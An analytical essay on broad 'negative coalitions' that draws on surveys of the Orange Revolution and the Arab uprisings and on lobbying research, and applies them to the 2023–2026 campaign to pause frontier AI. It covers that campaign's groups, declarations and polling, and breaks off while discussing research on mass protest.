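# Broad coalitions to pause AI development and the range of outcomes they may produce

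## What is a coalition against the status quo?

A coalition against the status quo is an alliance of people who reject a current policy or government but disagree about what should replace it. Campaigns to pause the development of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on such an alliance. Many people agree that companies should stop building more capable AI systems for a while, or at least slow down, but their reasons range from fear of human extinction to fear for their jobs. They also have different goals. Some want time for safety research before development continues, and others want to give the technology up. A successful campaign therefore could not satisfy all its supporters. Someone deciding whether to join has to consider both the chance of winning and how other people would use a win.

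In this debate, a pause means a temporary halt to training more capable AI systems, usually until developers or governments meet stated conditions. A stop or ban has no set end. The status quo is whatever continues if nobody agrees on an alternative, which for AI is continued development.

Political scientists call this kind of alliance a negative coalition. *The Semblance of Democratic Revolution* (Beissinger, 2013) defines it as a coalition whose members have very different preferences on most major political issues and whose main bond is their rejection of one particular outcome. Members can also have other bonds, as they did in the case Beissinger studied.

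Suppose a town council plans a road through a park. Neighbours who want quiet, shopkeepers who want a car park there instead and taxpayers who want no spending at all campaign together against the road, and the council drops it. A planning officer then drafts a plan for a smaller road, and the council votes only on that plan. The officer has agenda control, the power to decide which proposals come up for decision, in what wording and in what order. Suppose instead that the shopkeepers take over the campaign's committee and use the campaign's popularity to get their car park. This is capture, in which an actor with other aims takes over the direction of a movement or of the policy it won. In either case, the divergence is the gap between the park the neighbours hoped for and the park they have. It has to be measured at a stated date, because a park that is quiet after one year may have a road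 through it after ten.

Outcome variance is how widely a campaign's possible results are spread, regardless of how good they are on average. Suppose one of the neighbours scores every result, counting the original road as 0. A cautious campaign is equally likely to end at 1 or 3, and a broad campaign is equally likely to end at −6 or 10. Both average 2, but the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1 for the cautious campaign and 8 for the broad one. If both of the broad campaign's results were 3 points higher, its average would rise to 5 and its spread would stay at 8, making it riskier than the cautious campaign but better on average. Evidence that broad coalitions have unpredictable results is therefore not by itself evidence against joining them. Variance is also different from divergence. If councils always built a car park after such campaigns, the neighbours would face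 a large divergence but no variance.

### The origin of the idea

Robert Dix used the term "negative coalition" in 1984 to explain why some revolutionary movements in Latin America succeeded and others failed. According to Beissinger, Dix argued that the successful movements united different classes in rejecting the ruling regime. The regimes' own policies did much to create these coalitions, alienating so many people that moderates formed a loose alliance with militants.

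Dix wrote when the leading theories of revolution gave alliances little role. In *The Evolving Study of Revolution*, Beissinger (2023) describes a school that explained revolutions by rural class relations and the breakdown of state control, and treated individual choice as largely determined by those conditions. From the early 1990s, scholars paid more attention to how revolts unfold. Summarizing this newer work in 2001, Jack Goldstone listed coalitions among the factors that shape a revolution's course and outcome.

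In 1994, Goldstone distinguished revolutions from social movements by their mixed aims. A social movement concentrates on one set of issues, while in a revolution "groups seeking quite different goals" protest at once and the regime cannot deal with all of them. A campaign about AI fits neither description neatly, because it has a single issue but its members have quite different goals.

A similar pattern appears in the theory of elections. Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that an opposition can beat a government by offering several minorities what each wants on its own key issue. The next opposition can do the same, so governments may keep replacing one another without any of them having consensus support.

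Beissinger points out that Dix's account is incomplete. Many regimes behave outrageously and never face a coalition of this sort, so shared anger cannot fully explain why people unite. Finding the other reasons requires knowing what the participants thought, but in most revolutions nobody has asked them.

### Inside the Orange Revolution

Protests broke out in Ukraine on 21 November 2004 over a presidential election that officials had falsified in favour of Viktor Yanukovych, the candidate of President Leonid Kuchma's government. Up to a million people filled the Maidan, the main square of Kyiv, in temperatures as low as −12°C. They forced a new vote on 26 December, which Yanukovych's opponent, Viktor Yushchenko, won. Many commentators abroad saw the protests as a nation rising up for democratic values.

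Beissinger used two surveys to test that picture. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology interviewed 2,044 adults between 10 and 14 December 2004, after the main demonstrations but before the new vote. In March 2005 the Institute of Sociology of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences interviewed 1,801 adults for its yearly study of Ukrainian society. That questionnaire had 357 questions on subjects ranging from NATO to drinking habits, including some added about the election and the protests. Beissinger counted people as revolutionaries if they said they had both taken part in demonstrations and voted for Yushchenko on 26 December (or, in the earlier survey, intended to vote for him). They made up 18.6% of the March sample and 13.6% of the December one, which implies between 4.9 and 6.7 million people.

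The revolutionaries hardly differed in their opinions of President Kuchma. When asked to rate his work from 1 to 10, 93% of them gave a 3 or less, and 60% gave the lowest mark. People who had voted for Yushchenko but stayed home from the protests also disliked Kuchma, though their opinions varied much more.

The revolutionaries did not agree on what Ukraine should become. Yushchenko's bloc stood for democracy, privatisation and closer ties with the West. Only 34% of the revolutionaries thought Ukraine needed a multiparty system, and 38% thought it did not. Some 46% wanted to develop relations mainly with the West, 22% preferred Russia and its neighbours, and 33% wanted the country to rely on itself. Yushchenko made joining NATO a priority once in office, but only 30% of the revolutionaries favoured it. A majority opposed privatising large enterprises, and almost a quarter wanted to return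 to central planning.

Numbers like these could come from people with vague and inconsistent opinions, or from several camps that each have a fairly coherent programme. To find out which, Beissinger ran a latent class analysis on answers to nine policy questions. This statistical method sorts people into groups by the pattern of their answers. One standard criterion favoured three groups and another favoured four. He chose three because the fourth group would have held only 4% of the people and looked much like one of the others. Each of the three groups had about a third of the 247 participants in the analysis.

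| | Pro-market nationalists | Anti-market nationalists | Socialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiparty system | For | Sharply split | Not in favour |
| Privatising large firms and land | For | Against | Against |
| Foreign policy | Towards the West | Towards the West | Towards Russia |
| NATO membership | For | Mostly undecided, leaning for | Against |
| Official status for Russian | Against | Most strongly against | Split |
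| Average rating of Kuchma (1 to 10) | Under 2 | Under 2 | Under 2 |

Only the pro-market nationalists held roughly the same views as the politicians on the stage. The other two camps, about two-thirds of the crowd, helped bring to power a party whose economic programme they opposed. Some 46% of the revolutionaries said their vote for Yushchenko had depended on another politician's endorsement, most often Yulia Tymoshenko's.

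Language and national identity formed a second bond, so the clearest case of a negative coalition on record did have something positive in common, though not a policy. This is Beissinger's answer to the gap in Dix. Among the revolutionaries, 92% called Ukrainian their native language, compared with 31% of those who opposed the revolution. Half of the revolutionaries came from Western Ukraine, which has 18% of the population. All three camps were overwhelmingly proud to be Ukrainian. With other factors held constant, having Ukrainian as a native language raised the odds of joining the protests, rather than only supporting them at the ballot box, by 117%.

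The March 2005 answers may be unreliable because people gave them after their side had won. Of those who said they had voted, 62% claimed to have chosen Yushchenko, whose official share was 52%. Beissinger estimates that no more than 10 to 12% of the sample answered falsely. People who falsely claimed to have protested would make the crowd look more mixed than it was. The December survey, which interviewers finished before anyone knew the outcome, provides a check. Suppose its lower protest figure of 13.6% is right, the additional protesters reported in March were all pretending, and none of the pretenders favoured a multiparty system. Even then, support for a multiparty system among the real protesters would be just under half. The near-unanimity about Kuchma is harder to check this way because the December questionnaire dealt almost entirely with voting and protest. People who have just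 driven out a president may also remember disliking him more than they did.

The survey answers are also hard to interpret. Ukrainians distrusted political parties in general, which must have lowered support for a multiparty system. Even among the revolutionaries who trusted parties, though, only 42% were in favour. In the December survey, 40% of the revolutionaries chose the defence of "a just, democratic society" as one of the two main reasons for the protests. Beissinger stresses that this is a minority, but two-thirds chose electoral fraud, and anger about a stolen election is surely a democratic motive of some kind. The surveys are strong evidence that the crowd had no common programme, but weaker evidence that it cared little for democracy.

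### Tunisia and Egypt

Surveys about the uprisings that toppled the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt in early 2011 allow a rougher comparison. In *Explaining Divergent Revolutionary Coalitions*, Beissinger, Jamal and Mazur (2015) used the Arab Barometer, a set of national opinion surveys to which they had helped add questions about the protests. Of the 1,220 people interviewed in Egypt in June and July 2011, 98 had taken part in the protests, as had 192 of the 1,196 interviewed in Tunisia that autumn.

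Among participants, 67% in Egypt and 77% in Tunisia named the economy as the most important or second most important reason for the protests. Corruption followed, at 56% and 60%. Fewer participants, 29% in Egypt and 50% in Tunisia, named civil and political freedom, which most foreign coverage had treated as the purpose of the protests.

The two crowds also came from different parts of society. In Egypt, 55% of the participants had middle-class occupations, more than twice the share in the population, and few were workers, students or unemployed. In Tunisia, those three groups made up more than half of the participants. The Tunisian coalition was younger and much broader than the Egyptian one. Beissinger and colleagues trace the difference to the regimes. Hosni Mubarak's government in Egypt had cut the welfare benefits and public jobs that the middle class relied on, while Tunisia's ruler,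 Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had presided over mass youth unemployment and neglect of the provinces. In that sense, a government partly determines who opposes it by which groups it harms.

These surveys are weaker evidence about negative coalitions than the Ukrainian ones. With 98 participants, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, not counting errors from bad memory or boasting. The interviewers asked why citizens in general had protested, not why the respondent had. The article also has no counterpart to the three Ukrainian camps, so it leaves open how far the protesters disagreed about policy. In 2013, Beissinger described these two uprisings as negative coalitions with no dominant grievance, based on an earlier analysis of the same surveys. The 2015 article instead describes economic grievances as dominant, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier description.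 A crowd in which three-quarters point to the economy has more in common than the one on the Maidan, but its members may still disagree completely about how to fix the economy.

A survey taken afterwards also gives only a single picture of a process that changes over time. Christopher Barrie's *The Process of Revolutionary Protest* combines surveys with interviews and a catalogue of protest events in Tunisia, and finds that the factors associated with taking part changed markedly during the uprising. Protest grew by bringing in new groups, which generated new demands, including democratic ones. Barrie considers coalition-building essential to a democratic revolution. Beissinger tends to see a coalition's diversity as a weakness that comes with the method, but on Barrie's account it can also turn a protest about jobs into a demand for free elections. What members want when they join is therefore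 an imperfect guide to what the coalition will want later.

### Why speed and size produce a mixture

Beissinger attributes the mixed crowd to its organisers' strategy. An unarmed opposition in a capital city is within easy reach of the police, so it relies on its size for protection. A government can hardly identify and punish hundreds of thousands of people, and a massacre in full public view may bring out even more protesters. The organisers therefore need very large numbers of people within days or weeks.

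The need for size and the need for speed both work against agreement. A larger group has to contain more kinds of people. If the Orange organisers had admitted only those who favoured a multiparty system, they would have kept about a third of their crowd, and each further condition would have cut it again. Speed then leaves too little time to build agreement among those who join. A guerrilla movement in the countryside has years to train its recruits, reward the loyal and expel dissenters, which nobody can do on a city square in a fortnight. The leaders therefore end up bringing together everyone who is against the government and picking the demand that the fewest people will object to. In *Mark R. Beissinger*, an interview with Ferenc Laczó about Beissinger's later book on urban revolutions, Beissinger says that the demands in such revolts are minimal and that their coalitions include everybody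 who wants the ruler gone, whatever their beliefs.

In *What's New in Revolutions?*, a review of Beissinger's book, Sidney Tarrow emphasizes how abstract the shared goal is. Very different groups can unite behind a word like "democracy" because each can interpret it in its own way, but the same vagueness makes the alliance fragile once the opponent has gone. Tarrow doubts that revolutions fall into types as cleanly as Beissinger suggests. The Tunisian revolution began with economic demands in the provinces and became an urban revolt like Ukraine's only as it neared the capital.

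### How a policy campaign differs

All of this evidence comes from revolutions, which Beissinger defines in the same interview as "a mass siege of an established government by its own population". People who campaign for an AI law in a democracy leave the government in place, which changes what happens if they win. Victorious revolutionaries, or whoever pushes them aside, have to run the country. If a policy campaign succeeds, existing ministries draft the rule, existing courts interpret it, and a later majority in the legislature can amend or repeal it. This would probably keep the results within a narrower range than those of revolutions. It also means that campaigners may have less control over the agenda than revolutionaries who take office themselves.

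A campaign in a democracy also has more time than the Maidan protesters had, and faces less risk. It can last for years and its organisers do not need a crowd for protection, so they could write a detailed programme and turn away people who reject it. They are therefore under less pressure to accept a coalition as mixed as the Maidan's, and breadth becomes more of a choice. But signing a petition takes almost no effort, so the signatories may include many people who care only a little and have not thought about what should follow. The people on the Maidan had at least shown how strongly they felt by standing in the cold under a hostile government.

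A coalition against AI development may also lack the second bond, a shared identity. The Orange camps shared a language and a strong national pride, which helped them act together when their programmes conflicted. Opponents of AI development who come from rival parties or different countries have no obvious equivalent. If Beissinger is right about how much identity mattered in Ukraine, such a coalition will be harder to assemble than the breadth of public worry suggests.

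Campaigns also differ in the kind of win they need. A blocking win stops a proposal or removes a government or policy, without settling what comes next. An enacting win puts a specific new rule in force. A blocking win was enough for the Orange protesters on the Maidan, who needed Kuchma's side to go and could leave the question of NATO for later. It is also enough for opponents of a planned data centre. A pause on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems of the day, needs an enacting win, because development continues unless somebody acts. Legislators would have to specify which systems the pause covers, who checks that companies obey, and what would end it. A coalition seeking a pause therefore has to settle a good deal that the Orange protesters could leave open. Even a carefully written pause can leave undecided what anyone may build after it ends, and the coalition's members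 disagree about that.

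## Who wants AI development paused, and what does each group want?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on extreme risks from new technology, arranged all the main joint texts and events in the campaign for a pause. The campaign has no leader or common membership list. Since the first joint text, its supporters have become more varied and its demand has changed.

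### The joint texts and the Assembly

In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training state-of-the-art systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). People could sign and still want to build the technology. Elon Musk, for example, signed and later founded his own laboratory, xAI. The letter set no maximum length for the pause, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The laboratories carried on, and no government stepped in.

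FLI dropped the fixed period in the Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports over 50,000 signatories. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, several evangelical leaders and Prince Harry.

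A government that wanted to enact that sentence would have to add many details. FLI defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, but developers cannot be sure before they train a system whether it will meet that definition. A law would therefore need a measurable limit, probably well below superintelligence. The signatories also did not specify who would certify the scientific consensus, whether an opinion poll could establish public buy-in, or who would enforce the ban.

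The signatories disagree about what kind of demand the statement makes. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In FLI's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), Bengio talked about what scientists must work out in order to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called building it immoral and "completely unnecessary". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. The statement's two conditions allow all of these people to sign, because those who expect scientists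 to solve the safety problem can read it as a pause, while those who think that will never happen can read it as a permanent ban.

The third text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is much longer, with 33 principles. Its supporters wrote it in a series of workshops and ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans, as Hardin (2026) recounts in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. By late 2026, 908 individuals had signed it and 313 organisations supported it. The principle closest to a pause would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree "that it can be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The 2025 statement required agreement that it *will* be done safely. The declaration's test is looser, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists while doubting that companies would use it.

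Most of the other principles deal with AI that people already use. Signatories want labels on AI-generated content, safety tests for chatbots, legal liability for developers and criminal penalties for some executives. One principle goes further than the superintelligence clause by ruling out systems designed so that they can "autonomously self-improve". Read strictly, it could restrict research that leading companies are doing now. The Declaration does not rank the principles or name an authority to apply them, so a legislator could adopt the popular ones about children and labelling, leave out the halt, and still claim to have followed the Declaration.

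On 15 September 2026, FLI brought several hundred people together in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that the speakers included actors, clergy of several denominations and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, told the audience, "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes." He asked President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill with the same two aims. Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026) reports that Steve Bannon also wanted AI slowed down, but thought Congress would take too long and said the president should act alone. The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed a pause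 on advanced AI.

Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, observed that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what they should be. Sanders and Bannon were furthest apart on China. Bannon wanted the United States to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party. Their positions could be compatible, since rivals have signed arms treaties while restricting trade with each other. But access to American chips is one of the main things Washington could offer Beijing in return for a pause, and Bannon's quarantine would rule it out.

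### What each group wants

The table gives the main position of each group. Individual members often differ from it, and several groups overlap.

| Group | Main grievance | Preferred rule | Who should decide | When a halt should end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People worried about extinction | AI that escapes human control could kill everyone | A pause on more capable systems, or a ban on superintelligence | Governments, ideally by international agreement | When developers can show that it is safe; for some, never |
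| Unions and artists | Lost jobs and unpaid use of creative work | Bargaining rights, copyright protection, limits on AI at work | Workers, together with lawmakers | Main union statement asks for no general halt |
| Religious groups | Machines that replace people and weaken families | No race to superintelligence, but useful AI tools | Mostly left open | Disputed, since some object on moral grounds as well as safety |
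| Populist right | The power of technology companies, and China's use of American technology | Restrictions at home and no technology for China | The president | Left open |
| Progressive left | Lost jobs and the power of technology companies | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Congress, and a treaty with China | Left to the terms of the law or treaty |
| Opponents of data centres | Energy costs and other local effects | A local ban, or strict conditions | Local residents and their governments | When a project meets their conditions; for some, never |
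| Consumer groups | Dangerous products, cyberattacks, possible loss of control | A court order against new models | A judge | When the court lifts the order |

The people most worried about extinction are also the ones who most want a halt in itself. PauseAI is an international network of volunteer groups, and PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, says in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that only two people came to its first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. In September 2026 tens of thousands signed up within days, after news of AI agents hacking companies and a researcher's warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. The group wants the government to stop companies from developing the next generation of AI, which Miller says would give people time to "get things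 under control".

Even these groups disagree about how long that would take. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, have drafted an international agreement that could postpone superintelligence for several decades. ControlAI, which lobbies politicians, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Stop AI, a protest group, wants a permanent ban. A pause of two or three years would satisfy some of PauseAI's supporters but almost nobody at Stop AI.

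PauseAI's membership is mixed too. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group is a big tent for people with all sorts of worries about AI, as long as they accept its proposed solutions. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. The director sees a real danger that PauseAI could become simply an anti-AI group, so its volunteers keep their message to politicians on extinction and return to it when somebody raises data centres. The estimate is one organiser's impression of a small national group, and people who joined in Britain after the extinction warnings of September 2026 may well be different. Still, it suggests a gap between members and spokespeople like the one on the Maidan.

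Unions want a say in how employers use AI. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, endorsed the March 2026 Declaration through its Tech Institute but attached its own statement. In it, the federation supports "the spirit of the Principles" and adds eight policies, which include stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a role for workers in AI research, but not a pause. The institute does reject the idea that AI adoption is inevitable, and wants workers to help decide when and how companies develop AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers also signed the Declaration. These unions could get most of what they want even if companies kept training frontier models.

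Religious leaders and social conservatives worry about what AI does to people even when it works as intended. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, objects to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters", which would allow development within such limits. Moore is less open to superintelligence, but he wants companies to rapidly develop AI tools that cure diseases.

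The populist right and the progressive left share a complaint about corporate power. Bannon told the Assembly that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore", and Sanders told AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who favour regulation. Sanders also stressed the loss of "tens of millions of jobs". Their remedies differ in who would hold power afterwards. A treaty or an act of Congress would bind later presidents to some extent, but a president who slows AI by executive action can speed it up again the same way.

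Opposition to data centres is the most local part of the coalition. In a survey of 1,330 US citizens by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026, 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Building elsewhere could satisfy many residents without slowing frontier AI. Others object to AI itself, so the campaigns against data centres and for an AI pause share some members.

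London has a version of this alliance. Pull the Plug, a British group, campaigns against misinformation, surveillance, environmental damage, harm to marginalised groups and the use of copyrighted work to train AI. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for regulation and more democratic oversight, and does not mention extinction. When PauseAI UK planned a joint protest with Pull the Plug, PauseAI UK's organiser expected it to be the first to bring together different kinds of AI activist groups. Joint protests of this kind commit neither side to the other's demands, and PauseAI UK kept its own sign-up page and its own demands about slowing frontier development so that the public would not confuse the two groups. In late 2026 they held separate marches. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people came to PauseAI's march on 21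 November, and hundreds to the march held by Pull the Plug and the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion on 5 December.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profit consumer groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The groups rely on California's unfair competition law, and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. They say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with these harms. The complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits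 Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

Three of the four plaintiffs had signed the March Declaration, but their lawsuit asks for something much broader than the declaration's superintelligence clause. Every other group would normally need to get a pause enacted, whereas a court order could stop development before any legislature had agreed on a rule. The judge would then have to decide which models the order covers and what would end it, and the plaintiffs would have limited control over those decisions.

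### What the public supports

About two-thirds of Americans support a halt to AI development when pollsters propose one, and the share hardly changes with the terms. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025, found 67% in favour of temporarily halting work on AI that is better than people at most tasks, until the government had introduced stronger rules, and 16% against. A few weeks later, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) found that 69% of 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, while 9% disagreed. In a September 2026 poll,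 68% of voters supported the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

One of these halts would end when legislators pass new regulations, which could take a year, and another when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, which might never happen. Similar support for both suggests that most people are reacting to the current course of AI and haven't settled on what to do about it. Some of the support also comes from the question format, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding proposal when nobody mentions its drawbacks or offers an alternative.

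The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is the most useful poll on this point because it made people choose between policies. In June 2026, the institute, which favours regulation, showed 1,007 likely voters pairs of policies, along with the main argument against each policy. The ban in these questions would stop systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

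| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
| Ban or mandatory safety standards | 66% to 21% for the standards |
| No local data centres or data centres without AI rules | 57% to 21% for no data centres |
| No local data centres or data centres with AI safeguards | 47% to 38% for the safeguards |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when standards became the alternative. The institute concludes that voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than asking for a ban. A September 2026 poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

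The comparison is somewhat biased against the ban. The question described the standards as safeguards that would keep AI from evading human control. Anyone who believed that had little reason to choose a ban, but many supporters of a pause argue that nobody yet knows how to build such safeguards. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Taken literally, that is a conditional ban on superintelligence. Voters seem to want control first and to be flexible about how to achieve it, so their support for a pause would probably depend on whether they thought standards could work.

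The Bryson Gillette survey also asked whether superhuman AI should be developed at all. 30% of adults said it never should be, and about 34% said it should be developed only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. FLI's press release for the 2025 statement described the combined 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement on safety, although almost half of them had answered "never".

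No single reason for not developing superhuman AI stands out among the six risks that respondents rated. Extinction and loss of control were each considered good reasons by 66%, the concentration of power and the replacement of human decision-making by 65%, and the other two by only slightly fewer. For AI at the level of human experts, 61% considered mass unemployment a good reason not to develop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a similar pattern from an AP-NORC poll, in which 64% said that AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. If each figure is close to 80%, at least 60% of adults must hold both views. The public therefore does not divide into one group afraid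 of extinction and another afraid of losing jobs. However, respondents did not have to choose between the two goals.

### How far is this a negative coalition?

The organised groups fit most of Beissinger's definition. Sanders and Bannon disagree about nearly every other political issue, and their supporters came together mainly to oppose the way AI companies are behaving. But the March 2026 Declaration also commits its signatories to human control, off switches, company liability and the protection of children, and large majorities of the public in both main parties support these aims. The signatories wrote them down before winning anything, which gives them more of a common programme than the crowd on the Maidan had. FLI has also tried to give the movement a shared identity, which such coalitions otherwise lack, by calling it "pro-human". It is too early to tell whether that label means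 as much to supporters as language and nationality did in Ukraine.

The groups agree much less on the pause itself. They support a conditional ban on superintelligence, but they have not agreed on a limit for the systems companies are training now, who would enforce it, or how to treat China. The coalition looks more united in surveys of the general public than in its leaders' speeches, but most people surveyed have never joined a group. There is little data on the members themselves beyond the Australian director's estimate.

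The groups would probably divide most sharply over ending a halt. Suppose after some years scientists agree that they can build a superintelligence that reliably does what its owners ask. Many people who fear extinction would then lose their main reason for supporting the ban. But this could be the worst case for unions, because an employer can replace far more workers with a reliable machine than with an unreliable one. Moore would still think it wrong to build, and Bannon and Sanders would want to know who owned it.

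## Do mixed coalitions win more often?

A broad coalition brings risks that a narrow one avoids, so joining one is worthwhile only if it makes a win more likely. Research on lobbying suggests that a diverse membership often helps modestly when the members agree on a specific proposal. There is much less evidence about coalitions whose members want different things after a win, as opponents of AI development do.

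### Lobbying coalitions

Four political scientists have studied the question directly. *When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) compares coalitions in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz, 2017) examines which bills get past committee in the US Congress. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) looks at the joint comments that groups send to US agencies about draft regulations. *Strange Bedfellows* (Phinney, 2017) follows the groups that lobbied for poor people before the 1996 US welfare reform.

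| Study | Sample | What counts as diversity | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk | 122 coalitions on 50 issues | Range of social and economic interests | Getting the preferred policy | Diversity helps on prominent issues and hurts on obscure ones |
| Lorenz | 4,757 bills, 2005–2014 | Number of industries and causes in favour, minus the number against | A committee works on the bill or sends it to the full chamber | Diversity helps |
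| Dwidar | Nearly 350 draft rules, 2005–2015 | Different kinds of organisation; separately, different party leanings | The final rule shares wording with the comment | Mixing organisations helps, mixing parties does not |
| Phinney | One reform, studied in depth | Partners from different fields | Influence on the reform | Diverse partners made up for a lack of money |

Lorenz's study has the clearest numbers. It sorts organisations into 430 industries and causes, so three drug companies count as one interest, while a doctors' association, an insurer and a patients' group count as three. Bills one standard deviation above the average lead in diversity led by about 18 more interests than bills one standard deviation below it, and their predicted chance of committee action was about nine percentage points higher. That is sizeable, since committees approved only about 21% of the bills in the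 sample. In the same comparison for the number of supporting organisations, the bills with more supporters had a predicted chance about eleven points lower.

In Lorenz's main model, when a bill's supporters already outnumber its opponents, adding ten organisations from ten new industries or causes is associated with about 23% higher odds of committee action. Adding ten from interests already in the coalition is associated with about 12% lower odds. These figures suggest that a campaign for a pause would gain more from its first nurses' union than from another AI safety group.

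Party mattered far more than either. A majority-party sponsor with a seat on the committee had an advantage over a minority-party sponsor outside it equivalent to about 76 extra interests. Diversity made no statistically reliable difference for minority-party bills, and campaign contributions made none overall.

These are correlations, and groups may back bills they already expect to advance. Lorenz controlled for the number of groups lobbying on each bill, which removes part of this problem. Committee action is also an early stage, and many bills that reach it never become law.

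Junk's results depend on how many advocates are active on an issue. Junk argues that when many are active, politicians worry more about a backlash against a policy with narrow support, and coalition members have more reason to overcome their differences. A pause on frontier AI would be a prominent issue, so breadth should help with the main vote. But the clauses that define which systems a pause covers may attract far fewer lobbyists, and a varied coalition might do worse than a uniform one on those clauses.

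Dwidar measured influence by running plagiarism-detection software on the comments and the final rules. Agencies often copy suggested wording exactly, as Dwidar explains in *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (Niskanen Center, 2019), and a few words can decide whom a rule protects. Coalitions had significantly more of their language adopted when they joined different kinds of organisation, such as a business and a civil liberties group, but not when they joined Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups. This is a reason to doubt that the political range of the alliance between Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon will make it persuasive. But legislators, who run for election, may care more than agency staff about support from both parties.

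A second study by Dwidar, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (2021), looked at groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. Coalition work alone did not predict influence on behalf of their most disadvantaged members, but a diverse membership and more money did. *Power to the Partners* (Dwidar, 2025) lists four earlier studies that found no link or a negative one between coalition-building and results, and five that found a positive one.

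None of these studies measures how much coalition members disagree about what should happen next. The organisations in Lorenz's data had taken the same side on a bill, and those in Dwidar's had signed the same comment to an agency. A company and a civil liberties group that sign such a comment form a varied coalition, but they have already agreed on what they want from the rule. The evidence therefore applies best to an AI coalition that has written its bill.

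### Mass protest

The best-known evidence for broad movements comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede between 1900 and 2006. The non-violent campaigns achieved their stated goals 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the gap to participation, since the average non-violent campaign had about 200,000 members, roughly four times as many as the average violent one.

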